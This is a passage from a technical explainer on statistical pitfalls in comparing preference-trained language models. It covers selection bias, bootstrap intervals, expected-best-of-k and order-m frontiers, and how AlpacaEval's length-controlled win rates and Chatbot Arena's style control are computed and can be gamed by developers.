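*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a best score can leave uncertain. AdaDPO is a version of DPO that changes the balance between promoting preferred answers and suppressing rejected ones. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method once at each of 16 combinations of learning rate and β, and reported each method's best result.

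On AlpacaEval, AdaDPO's best win rate was 46.1% and DPO's was 44.5%, with answers of almost the same length. Each had a reported error of 1.8 points, as the formula predicts for 805 prompts, so the 1.6-point gap is well within the noise. The same is true of the length-controlled win rates (estimates of the win rate at the baseline's answer length), which were 48.3% and 46.4%. On Arena-Hard, DPO led 42.9% to 41.5%, with overlapping 95% intervals. Both methods had 16 tries, so selection bias should largely cancel when comparing them, but each best score is still probably too high.

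The full set of results is better evidence than the best scores, because it doesn't depend on selecting the highest ones. AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of the 16 combinations and the higher raw win rate in 9. A fair coin gives at least 13 heads in 16 tosses about 1% of the time, and at least 9 about 40% of the time. The 16 comparisons all use the same prompts, so they are not independent and the evidence is weaker than the 1% suggests.

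Selection does more damage when nobody outside can see the other scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on answers from two anonymous models. They found that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

To measure how much luck could contribute, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Each identical copy's score had a margin of about 20 points either way. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average. Meta's versions were presumably not identical,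 so real differences would have contributed as well. Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies is easy to interpret regardless of who runs it.

### Scoring the chosen points on new prompts

The most direct correction for selection bias is to choose the frontier on one set of prompts and score it on another:

1. Split the prompts at random into a selection set and a scoring set.
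2. Measure every checkpoint on the selection set and build the frontier.
3. Measure the chosen checkpoints again on the scoring set, and report the new lengths and win rates.

Luck on the selection prompts doesn't carry over to the new ones, so the new scores are right on average. In the example of ten equally good checkpoints, the winner's expected score falls from 58.1% to 55%. Some of the chosen points may now dominate others, but the developer should still report them all, because discarding the dominated ones would be a second round of selection.

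The split makes the final scores less precise. Halving AlpacaEval's 805 prompts raises the standard error from 1.8 to 2.5 points. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results recovers much of the lost precision, but the halves may select different checkpoints, and then the average doesn't describe any one model. If the selection set is small, the developer will often miss the best checkpoints, and the re-scored frontier will be lower than the true one.

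In *ODIN*'s human comparison, students judged responses to prompts drawn from the same 300 used for GPT-4's verdicts. Their votes could correct for luck in those verdicts, but not for a checkpoint that happened to suit the prompts.

Evaluating on new prompts also leaves training luck in the estimate. It measures how good a particular checkpoint is, which is enough for a developer about to deploy it. A claim about the training method requires retraining the chosen configuration with new seeds.

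### Resampling the prompts

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing prompts. For two frontiers, the steps are:

1. Draw n prompts at random from the n test prompts, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the mean length and win rate of every checkpoint of both methods on this same draw.
3. Rebuild both frontiers and record the gap at each length of interest.
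4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded gaps is the interval.

Using the same draw for both methods keeps the benefit of shared prompts and accounts for errors in length as well as quality. Wang applied this to two training curves on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Resampling the tasks separately for each model showed no meaningful difference between the curves. Resampling them jointly gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, which rose to 3.5 after averaging five consecutive checkpoints.

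The bootstrap doesn't correct selection bias, because each resample starts from scores that already include luck. If ten checkpoints are equally good, their observed scores vary by one standard error, and the best of them averages 1.54 standard errors above the truth. Resampling adds about as much variation again, so the resampled scores vary by √2 standard errors, and the best of them averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18 standard errors above the truth. A common correction subtracts the difference between the average resampled best and the observed best, but here that difference averages 0.64 standard errors, less than half of the 1.54 bias.

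If both methods have the same number of checkpoints with a similar spread, the biases mostly cancel in the gap between their frontiers. Otherwise, the developer can choose the frontiers on the prompts in each draw and score them on the roughly 37% of prompts that the draw leaves out. Either way, the interval covers only the noise from testing these particular models, not how much the frontiers would change if the developer trained the models again.

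### The expected best of k configurations

Scoring the selected configurations on new prompts corrects for scores that were high by chance, but a larger search still tends to find a better configuration. Suppose the true win rates of a method's configurations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 100 is typically about 5 points above the mean, and the best of 10 about 3 points above. A developer who tries 100 configurations would therefore lead one who tries 10 by about 2 points, even if their methods were equally good.

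*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by estimating how well each method would do with the same number of configurations, k. Sort the N observed scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_N. A randomly chosen configuration scores at most vᵢ with probability i/N, and k of them all do so with probability (i/N)^k. Therefore

expected best of k = Σ vᵢ × [(i/N)^k − ((i − 1)/N)^k].

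If four configurations score 50, 54, 55 and 58, the weights for k = 2 are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best is 55.8.

Which method does better can depend on k, the number of configurations tried. In one of the paper's examples, a simple classifier had higher expected accuracy with up to 10 configurations, but a neural network did better with more. For a frontier, the developer applies the formula at each length limit, using each configuration's best score within that limit. The developer should decide in advance how to handle configurations that produce nothing short enough.

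Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, point out that the formula is biased downward because it in effect allows the same configuration to be drawn twice. Their alternative averages the best score over every set of k different configurations, which gives 56.3 in the example. In a simulation with 25 configurations, the original formula ranked the wrong classifier first once k reached 20. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three formulas and found that the two biased ones led to fewer wrong conclusions than the unbiased one, apparently because their estimates varied less. The choice of formula matters little when k is much smaller than N.

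Bootstrapping the configurations fails for a different reason from bootstrapping the prompts. No resample can contain a configuration better than the best one tried, so the intervals are too narrow at the top. In Tang and colleagues' simulations with 50 configurations, 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by k = 20.

Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, developed intervals that do achieve their stated coverage. They bound the probability that one configuration scores below any given value, then raise those bounds to the power k to get bounds for the best of k configurations. At 80% confidence, useful bounds up to k require about 6.25 × k configurations, so 50 runs are enough for k = 8. Most preference-training studies use far fewer, but smaller samples can be seriously misleading. In one of the paper's examples, two samples of 25 configurations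 from the same search led to different conclusions about whether one classifier would ever overtake the other.

These formulas all assume that configurations are chosen independently at random, so they would be only approximate for *ODIN*'s grid search. The scores also still contain evaluation noise. Using the same k gives both methods a similar number of chances to benefit from that noise, but doesn't remove it.

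### Order-m frontiers

Cazals, Florens and Simar (2001), in *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation*, developed a closely related method for studying production costs. Applied to answer length, their order-m frontier at a limit L is the expected best win rate among m checkpoints drawn at random from those with answer length at most L. It can be computed by applying the expected-best formula to only those checkpoints. A small m reduces the influence of a single lucky checkpoint, and the result approaches the ordinary staircase as m increases.

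For A and B, with m = 2:

| Length limit | A: staircase | B: staircase | A: order-2 | B: order-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 52 | 58 | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| 320 | 57 | 59 | 53.8 | 57.0 |
| 360 | 60 | 59 | 56.0 | 57.0 |

At 360 tokens, A leads by a point on the staircase, but B leads by a point on the order-2 frontier, because A's lead depends on one checkpoint. If that checkpoint is as good as its score suggests, the order-2 frontier understates what A can do. The order-2 frontier is best used to check whether a conclusion depends on a single checkpoint.

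The right m depends on the number of points. In Cazals and colleagues' data on about 10,000 French post offices, 27% of the offices did better than the estimated frontier with m = 30, and about 10% did with m = 50. With only 15 checkpoints, m = 30 would give the best one 87% of the weight, so the estimate would be close to the staircase. An order-m frontier can also fall as the limit rises, if the longer checkpoints are poor. *Partial frontiers are not quantiles* (2022) describes a variant, the order-α frontier, that replaces the expected maximum with a quantile, such as the win rate that 90% of the eligible checkpoints fall below.

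These frontiers are less sensitive to noise, but they don't estimate or subtract it. They also treat checkpoints as independent draws, so ten neighbouring checkpoints from one good run would count as ten separate successes.

### Attainment surfaces across seeds

When a developer can repeat the whole sweep with several training seeds, each repetition produces its own frontier. Computing a single frontier from all the pooled points would keep only the luckiest result at each length. *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of language-model designs, points out that overlaying the separate frontiers on one plot doesn't clearly show how they tend to vary.

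An attainment function gives the share of repetitions that reach a given target. For a length L and a quality Q,

attainment(L, Q) = (repetitions with a checkpoint no longer than L and at least as good as Q) / (all repetitions).

The 50% attainment surface is the boundary of the targets that at least half the repetitions reach. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Search-Based Software Engineering for Software Product Lines* (2014) compares it to a median, with the 25% and 75% surfaces as quartiles. Suppose five repetitions reach 54%, 56%, 57%, 57% and 61% within 300 tokens. The 50% surface is then at 57% at 300 tokens, while pooling the points would give 61%. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) describes software that calculates these surfaces and can plot either axis on a logarithmic scale.

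*Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing* (2016) describes a statistical test for comparing the attainment functions of two methods. It is similar to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. Such tests need several repetitions. With three per method, there are only 20 ways to divide the six frontiers into two groups of three, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance with a two-sided probability of 10%. With four per method, there are 70 ways, and the probability falls to about 3%.

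Attainment surfaces include training noise, which prompt resampling leaves out. But if selection inflates each repetition's frontier, it inflates the median frontier too. The developer should therefore score each repetition's chosen checkpoints on new prompts before calculating the surfaces.

### Fitting a smooth curve

Fitting a curve combines information from neighbouring lengths, so no single point determines the result. A simple choice is

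Q = a + b × log L, with b ≥ 0,

which means that quality never falls with length and that each doubling of length adds the same number of points. A more flexible method, isotonic regression, finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the data without assuming any other shape.

Both methods describe the average checkpoint at each length, not the best. Estimating the frontier itself requires a model such as

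Qᵢ = g(log Lᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ,

where g is the frontier, uᵢ ≥ 0 is how far checkpoint i is below it, and vᵢ is measurement noise. A checkpoint with a low score may be poor or unlucky, and the data alone barely distinguish the two. *Assignment at the Frontier* (2025), an economics paper, cites a proof that with normally distributed noise the best possible estimate improves only logarithmically as data accumulate. If the error shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, halving it means going from 20 checkpoints to 400. Researchers therefore usually assume a particular shape for the frontier and for the distribution of u. With a dozen checkpoints, those assumptions largely determine the answer.

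A more practical use of curve fitting avoids the maximum altogether. The developer fixes one configuration per method in advance, gets answers of several lengths by prompting, and fits

Q = a + b × log L + c × (1 for method B, 0 for method A).

Here c is B's upward shift. It is estimated from all the points, not only the best ones, so it has no selection bias. The model assumes that the two curves are parallel, so if they cross, c averages a gain at some lengths with a loss at others.

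Errors in length make the fitted curve too flat. The slope shrinks by the factor

variance of true lengths / (variance of true lengths + variance of the errors).

If the lengths of individual answers have a standard deviation of 150 tokens, a mean over 300 prompts has a standard error of 8.7 tokens. This error shrinks the estimated slope by less than 3% when checkpoints are as spread out as A's, which range from 200 to 360 tokens, but by 43% when the checkpoints' true mean lengths have a standard deviation of only 10 tokens. Errors in length also affect staircases, because a checkpoint that happened to write short answers on the test may appear to fit a limit that it usually exceeds.

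### A procedure for comparing two methods

1. Before training, set the range of lengths, the lengths at which to compare the methods, and the smallest gap worth detecting.
2. Estimate how many scoring prompts that gap requires. If the difference between two checkpoints' results on a single prompt has standard deviation s, an 80% chance of detecting a gap g takes about (2.8 × s/g)² prompts. With s = 50 points and g = 3, that is about 2,200.
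3. Set aside a separate group of prompts for selection.
4. Give both methods the same number of configurations, drawn at random from ranges fixed in advance, and save checkpoints at the same training steps.
5. Run every checkpoint on the same selection prompts with the same judge. Keep the length and verdict for each prompt.
6. Build each method's frontier and record which configurations and training steps are on it.
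7. Train those configurations again with new seeds, at least four per method if the budget allows. Score the checkpoints from the recorded steps on the scoring prompts, without choosing again.
8. Calculate the gap at the planned lengths. Resample the prompts jointly for both methods to get intervals, and report the variation between seeds alongside them.
9. If one method had more configurations after all, compare the expected best of k as well, with k well below the smaller number.
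10. Publish every operating point, including the dominated ones, with the numbers of configurations, seeds and prompts. Singh and colleagues recommend the same for leaderboards, where they would require the permanent publication of every submitted model's score.

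## How length-controlled win rates are computed

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers to the baseline's if both were the same length. Dubois and colleagues designed it for AlpacaEval to keep the convenience of a single number per model while removing the advantage of writing more. The estimate comes from a regression on verdicts the judge has already given, an approach OpenAI researchers applied to summaries in 2020.

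### The three terms of the regression

For each prompt x, the regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model m to the baseline b:

probability = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term),

where logistic(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. A sum of zero gives 50%. The terms are:

- model term = θ_m − θ_b
- length term = φ × tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / σ)
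- instruction term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The model term is the evaluated model's general advantage or disadvantage, which is the same on every prompt.

In the length term, σ is the standard deviation of the length differences between the two models across all prompts, so the regression measures each difference relative to what is typical for that pair. Tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1 (or at −1 for shorter answers), so each further increase in length has less effect, whereas a fixed penalty per token would keep growing. The coefficient φ measures how much the judge's verdicts on this model depend on length.

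The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder for the baseline than other prompts. A high γ_x means the baseline tends to do badly on prompt x, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how much the evaluated model benefits from that. If the baseline is weak at poetry, for instance, most opponents will win more often on requests for poems.

Here is the calculation for one prompt, with invented coefficients. The evaluated model's answer has 2,600 characters, the baseline's has 2,000, and σ is 600.

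| Term | Calculation | Actual lengths | Equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | θ_m − θ_b | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Length | 0.8 × tanh(600 / 600) | +0.61 | 0 |
| Instruction | 1.0 × 0.2 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Sum | | +0.41 | −0.20 |
| Predicted probability of a win | | 60% | 45% |

If both answers had the same length, the length term would be zero, because tanh(0) = 0, and the model's predicted chance of winning would fall from 60% to 45%. If its answer had been 1,200 characters longer than the baseline's instead of 600, the prediction at actual lengths would have been only slightly higher, at 64%.

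The length-controlled win rate is the average of the equal-length predictions over all 805 prompts:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x).

This formula preserves two properties of an ordinary win rate. A baseline compared with itself scores exactly 50%, because every term is zero. Swapping the two models turns a score of 45% into 55%, because every term changes sign.

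The coefficients also allow comparisons between models that were never evaluated against each other. If two models have model terms of −0.4 and −0.9 and the same instruction coefficient, the first should beat the second about 62% of the time at equal length, since logistic(0.5) = 0.62. Dubois and colleagues used this to predict the leaderboard for any other baseline.

### Fitting the coefficients

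The baseline is the same for every model on the leaderboard, so its own coefficients can be absorbed into the others. That leaves three coefficients per model and one difficulty value per prompt. With 120 models and 805 prompts, there are 1,165 values to estimate from 96,600 verdicts. Dubois and colleagues estimate them in this order:

1. Fit one regression to all the models together, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1, and keep only the prompt difficulties γ_x.
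2. For each model separately, fit θ, φ and ψ to that model's 805 verdicts, using the difficulties from step 1.
3. Set the length term to zero and average the predictions.

Because the models are fitted separately, adding a new one to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. Recalculating the difficulties each time would make them slightly more accurate, but the published scores would keep changing.

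It also means φ depends entirely on variation among one model's own answers. If the model wins more often on prompts where its answer is unusually long compared with the baseline's, φ will be positive. If its answers were longer than the baseline's by almost the same amount on every prompt, they would provide little evidence about φ, because the length term would be nearly constant and hard to separate from the model term.

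### How well the correction works

Dubois and colleagues tested whether a developer could still raise a score by changing the prompt. They ran six models with a request to be concise, with no extra instruction, and with a request for as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
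| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The correction shrinks GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41.4 points to 9.7 and almost eliminates Mixtral's. It does much less for Claude 2.1, which still gains 5 points when asked for detail. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca-7B, the range in points widens. As a share of the model's average score, it narrows from 55% to 33% for GPT-3.5 Turbo but grows from 36% to 40% for Alpaca-7B. Dubois and colleagues measure overall sensitivity to the prompt as the standard deviation across the three prompts divided by the mean, which falls from about 25% to 10%.

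Length-controlled win rates should still change somewhat when a model is asked to be brief or detailed. A request for brevity can make the model leave out something useful, and a request for detail can make it include more, so the answers may differ in quality as well as length.

The second test compared AlpacaEval's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes. Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test of the improvement gave a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but not significant at the usual 5% level. Arena voters may also favour long answers, and the Arena did not yet correct for this. The closer match therefore suggests that the uncorrected judge rewarded length more than people did, but it does not show that the corrected score is free of length bias.

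Models with short answers gained most from length control. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, as its win rate went from 15.8% raw to 30.2% controlled. Claude 3 Opus rose to 40.4% and Snorkel-Mistral fell to 30.0%, which reversed their order. The models that fell furthest in rank were open models that had gone through preference training. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's length bias, intentionally or not.

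### The truncation attack

Correcting for length gives developers a new way to cheat. Suppose a developer leaves intact the answers that clearly beat the baseline at about the same length, and cuts all the others to a few characters. The short answers lose and the intact ones win, so a simple regression would attribute the losses to length. It would predict a high win rate at equal length, even though the developer cut the short answers because they were weak.

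When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. To reduce this gap, they used regularisation, adding a small penalty on large values of φ during fitting. The model term then explains as much of the poor performance as it can, and the length term explains only what is left. This lowered the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, still 8.5 points above the raw one, and had almost no effect on the scores of models that had not been manipulated.

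### Balancing and normalising

Developers had proposed simpler corrections before the regression. One is the length-balanced win rate, which is the average of the model's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate on prompts where its answer is shorter. If a model wins 60% of 700 prompts with longer answers and 30% of 105 prompts with shorter ones, its raw win rate is 56% and its balanced rate is 45%.

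Each group gets half the weight, however small it is, so the balanced rate is noisy when a model almost always writes more than the baseline. The equal weighting also makes truncation a very effective way to raise the rate. A developer could keep 25 excellent long answers, cut the other 780 to almost nothing, and get a balanced win rate of 50% by winning all of the first group and none of the second.

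A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a number that increases with the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues tried several versions, and the best used a logistic function for the divisor. The result is no longer a true win rate. For example, if the divisor is 1.2 for the wordier model and 0.8 for the other, and the wordier model wins 70% of the time, the normalised scores are 58.3% and 37.5%, which don't add up to 100%. With the same divisors, a concise model that won 85% of the time would score 106%.

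| Metric | Sensitivity to concise and verbose prompts | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The length-controlled win rate does better than the length-balanced one on all three tests. Its advantage over the length-normalised rate is less clear, because the normalised rate is more resistant to truncation. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression-based length-controlled rate mainly because it still behaves like a win rate and measures a clearly defined quantity.

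### Matching the length of the reference answer

The regression predicts the result of a comparison at equal length, but a developer can also compare answers of similar length directly. Hu and colleagues built a version of AlpacaEval, called AdapAlpaca, to do this. They had GPT-4 write five reference answers to every prompt, at 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each of the evaluated model's answers with the reference answer in the same length range.

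The design follows from their account of why longer answers win. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability is how likely the judge is to accept the answer, and depends on qualities such as correctness and consistency but not on length. Information mass is how much information the answer contains, measured by conditional entropy, and it usually grows with length. In their view, length influences the judge mainly through information mass, so a fair comparison should use answers of similar length.

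The team checked the scores against human judgments using three sets of GPT-4 answers. One prompt asked for concise answers, another for detailed ones, and a third, the "quality enhancement" prompt, for detailed, relevant and logical ones. All figures are win rates in per cent.

| Prompt | Original baseline: people | Original baseline: judge | Length-controlled estimate | Matched length: people | Matched length: judge |
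|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is unreliable because it differs by up to 24 points from people's preferences against the original baseline. This is not a fair test, because those people were comparing answers of different lengths.

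People's choices between answers of matched length are a better standard, and the regression matches them reasonably well for the concise and detailed answers. But it gives the quality-enhancement prompt a win rate of 49.4%, no better than GPT-4 without the prompt, while people preferred the answers written with that prompt 58.9% of the time. This suggests that the regression may have attributed some real improvement to length.

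Even this comparison is imperfect, because the regression estimates how the model would do at the baseline's length, whereas AdapAlpaca brings the baseline to the model's length. A model that is good at long answers and poor at short ones could deserve different scores under the two methods. GPT-4 may also write worse when it has to stretch a simple answer to 800 words, which would inflate AdapAlpaca's scores for wordy models. AdapAlpaca's length ranges are wide enough that a 210-word answer can be compared with a 390-word one.

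The team also used AdapAlpaca to examine DPO, by comparing three sizes of the open model Tülu 2 with and without it.

| Model size | DPO's gain on AlpacaEval (points) | DPO's gain on AdapAlpaca (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.73 | 3.20 |
| 13 billion | 6.47 | 5.10 |
| 70 billion | 8.33 | 6.96 |

DPO made answers 39% to 45% longer, but 68% to 84% of its gain remained when the reference answers were of similar length. These shares somewhat overstate how much remained, because all the models started from higher win rates on AdapAlpaca, where the same improvement adds more points. Measured by the sum inside the logistic function, which accounts for the different starting points, 53% to 67% of the gain remained.

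### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena can't match the lengths of the responses it compares, because its users write their own prompts and vote on whatever two models produce. The research group LMSYS, which then ran the site, introduced style control in *Does style matter?* as a regression for these votes. The Arena already used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength β. Style control adds a term for each of four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

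probability that A wins = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z compares the two answers on one feature:

z = normalised value of (feature in A − feature in B) / (feature in A + feature in B).

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths measures the gap relative to the answers' lengths. Before normalisation, answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two gaps alike, since both are 20 tokens.

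The fit gave length a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, then between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when length was left out of the regression, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from their appearing in longer answers.

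Length had the largest coefficient, but it did not always have the largest effect on a model's rank:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus moved up eight places when the ranking controlled for formatting, but only two when it controlled for length. The size of a correction depends on both the coefficient and how unusual a model's style is, so a model with ordinary lengths and plain formatting can gain more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length.

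Style control uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each. A shared coefficient draws on far more votes and is harder for one developer to manipulate. But style control assumes that extra length helps every model equally, even if one model adds useful detail and another adds padding.

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational and may miss confounders that affect both length and quality. In its example, one model explains its steps on a reasoning question, which makes the answer longer and may also make it better. The regression can't separate these two effects.

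In 2026 the site, now run by a company called Arena, still publishes rankings both with and without style control. The leaderboard history it released that April includes both versions for text, vision, search and document tasks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard switched its default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. This exception implies that style control was the default for ordinary chat. Anyone quoting an Arena score should therefore state which version it comes from.

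Arena has added other corrections to the same regression. In May 2026 it began counting votes from conversations that start with one model and later compare two. In these comparisons, users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes an optional ranking, available since July 2026, that combines people's preferences with the accuracy of the claims in each answer. This ranking addresses factual errors, which style control does not, since even a short, plain answer can be wrong.

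### Mediators and confounders

Dubois and colleagues call length a mediator, while LMSYS calls it a confounder. Their regressions are similar, but the two terms imply different things about what the result measures.

A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. Exercise helps people live longer partly by lowering their blood pressure, so blood pressure is a mediator. A confounder influences both the cause and the outcome. Young people tend to exercise more and also have more years left to live, so age is a confounder. Adjusting for age gives a more accurate estimate of the effect of exercise, but adjusting for blood pressure removes the part of the effect that comes from lowering it.

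A model determines how much it writes, so length is one of the ways it affects the judge. The raw win rate correctly measures the model's whole effect on the judge, including any effect of longer answers. The length-controlled win rate measures only the part that doesn't depend on length, which statisticians call a controlled direct effect. The two rates measure different things, and the raw rate is not an erroneous version of the controlled one. The controlled rate is the better choice for someone who thinks length should not count, and the raw rate is better for someone who wants to know which answers the judge prefers as written.

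Arena took a similar position in July 2026, writing that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because formatting and prose are part of communicating well. The advantage a model gets when the earlier replies came from the same company is closer to a confounder. A popular company's models would benefit from it more often, whatever they wrote, so there is little reason to leave it in the score.

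Confounding can still distort a length-controlled win rate when a third factor affects both length and the verdict. Suppose a model matches the baseline's length on half of the prompts and wins 50% of those. On the other half, it adds worked steps that double the length of its answers, and it wins 70%, so its raw win rate is 60%. A regression would attribute the extra wins to length and put the length-controlled rate at 50%.

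That figure is right if the judge was responding to length alone, or if the model would have to drop the steps to match the baseline's length. It is too low if the judge valued the steps and the model could have kept them by cutting something less useful. The verdicts and lengths are the same in all three cases, so a regression on them can't distinguish the cases. To do that, a developer would have to ask the model for shorter answers and have the judge compare those.

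## Where frontiers and length-controlled win rates agree and disagree

A length-controlled win rate estimates how well a model would do at one length, the baseline's, while a frontier covers every length the developer measured. If one model leads another by a similar margin at all lengths, both methods rank them the same way. They can disagree when one model benefits more from extra length, or when the regression used to control for length gives a wrong estimate of its effect.

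### Two analyses of the same summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, analysed length in both ways. They used reinforcement learning on people's preferences to train models that summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. People preferred the summaries from the largest, 6.7-billion-parameter model to the posters' own summaries about 70% of the time. The model's summaries were also longer, so length could explain some of that preference.

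The first analysis was a regression that predicted people's choices from which model wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. Setting this logarithm to zero, which means equal lengths, lowered the preference for the model's summaries to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the gap between this model and a supervised model of the same size.

In the second analysis, Stiennon and colleagues plotted the quality of each model's summaries at a range of lengths. The model trained on preferences beat both the supervised model and the human-written reference summaries at every length. This is stronger evidence than the 65% win rate, which a model could also get by winning easily at some lengths and losing at others.

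### Parallel curves and crossing curves

The relation between the two analyses follows from the regression. Its prediction for a model is easiest to work with in log-odds, the sum inside the logistic function. Let t be the length term used for AlpacaEval, the tanh of the length difference in standard deviations. Leaving out the instruction term, two models C and D have

log-odds of C = a_C + s_C × t

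log-odds of D = a_D + s_D × t

where a is the model's strength at equal length and s is how much it gains from length. Subtracting gives

C's lead = (a_C − a_D) + (s_C − s_D) × t.

If the slopes are equal, the last term is zero and C's lead in log-odds is the same at every length. The length-controlled win rates, logistic(a_C) and logistic(a_D), therefore rank the models correctly at any length. The lead in percentage points can still vary. A lead of 0.4 in log-odds is worth about 10 points if the weaker model wins 50% of the time, but less than 4 if it wins 88%.

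If the slopes differ, the curves can cross. Suppose C has a strength of 0 and a slope of 0.2, while D has a strength of −0.1 and a slope of 0.6.

| Length relative to the baseline | C's win rate (%) | D's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation shorter | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| Equal | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| One standard deviation longer | 53.8 | 58.8 |
| Two standard deviations longer | 54.8 | 61.7 |

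A length-controlled leaderboard would rank C above D, 50.0% to 47.5%. But the curves cross at t = 0.25, about a quarter of a standard deviation above the baseline's length. If a standard deviation is 600 characters, D is better for anyone who wants answers more than about 150 characters longer than the baseline's.

A regression that estimates one length coefficient for all models cannot show two models' curves crossing, because the fitted curves are parallel by assumption. Stiennon and colleagues fitted this kind of regression, and Chatbot Arena's style control uses one too. AlpacaEval's regression gives each model its own length coefficient, but the leaderboard score uses only the prediction at equal length. Publishing each model's coefficient and standard deviation as well would let readers draw the whole curve.

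The frontiers appear to cross in Stiennon and colleagues' results on news articles. They had the articles summarized by the model trained on Reddit posts and by T5, a larger model trained on news summaries. People rated the summaries from 1 to 7, and a linear regression estimated how much each model's ratings rose with length.

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Standard deviation | Mean rating | Gain per 100 characters |
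|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Reddit preferences | 175 | 30 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| T5, trained on news | 316 | 95 | 5.92 | 0.30 |

If we draw straight lines through these averages, T5 leads by 0.25 points at 175 characters and the Reddit model leads by 0.47 at 300. The lines cross at about 218 characters. That length is 1.4 standard deviations above the Reddit model's average and 1.0 below T5's, so both models probably wrote some summaries of about that length. A single length-controlled rating would favour whichever model was better at the length the analyst chose.

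### Variation within a model and between settings

A more basic difference is that AlpacaEval's regression estimates the effect of length from variation between one model's answers to different prompts, while a frontier compares models or settings that produce different average lengths on the same prompts. The effect can differ between these two comparisons in size and even in direction.

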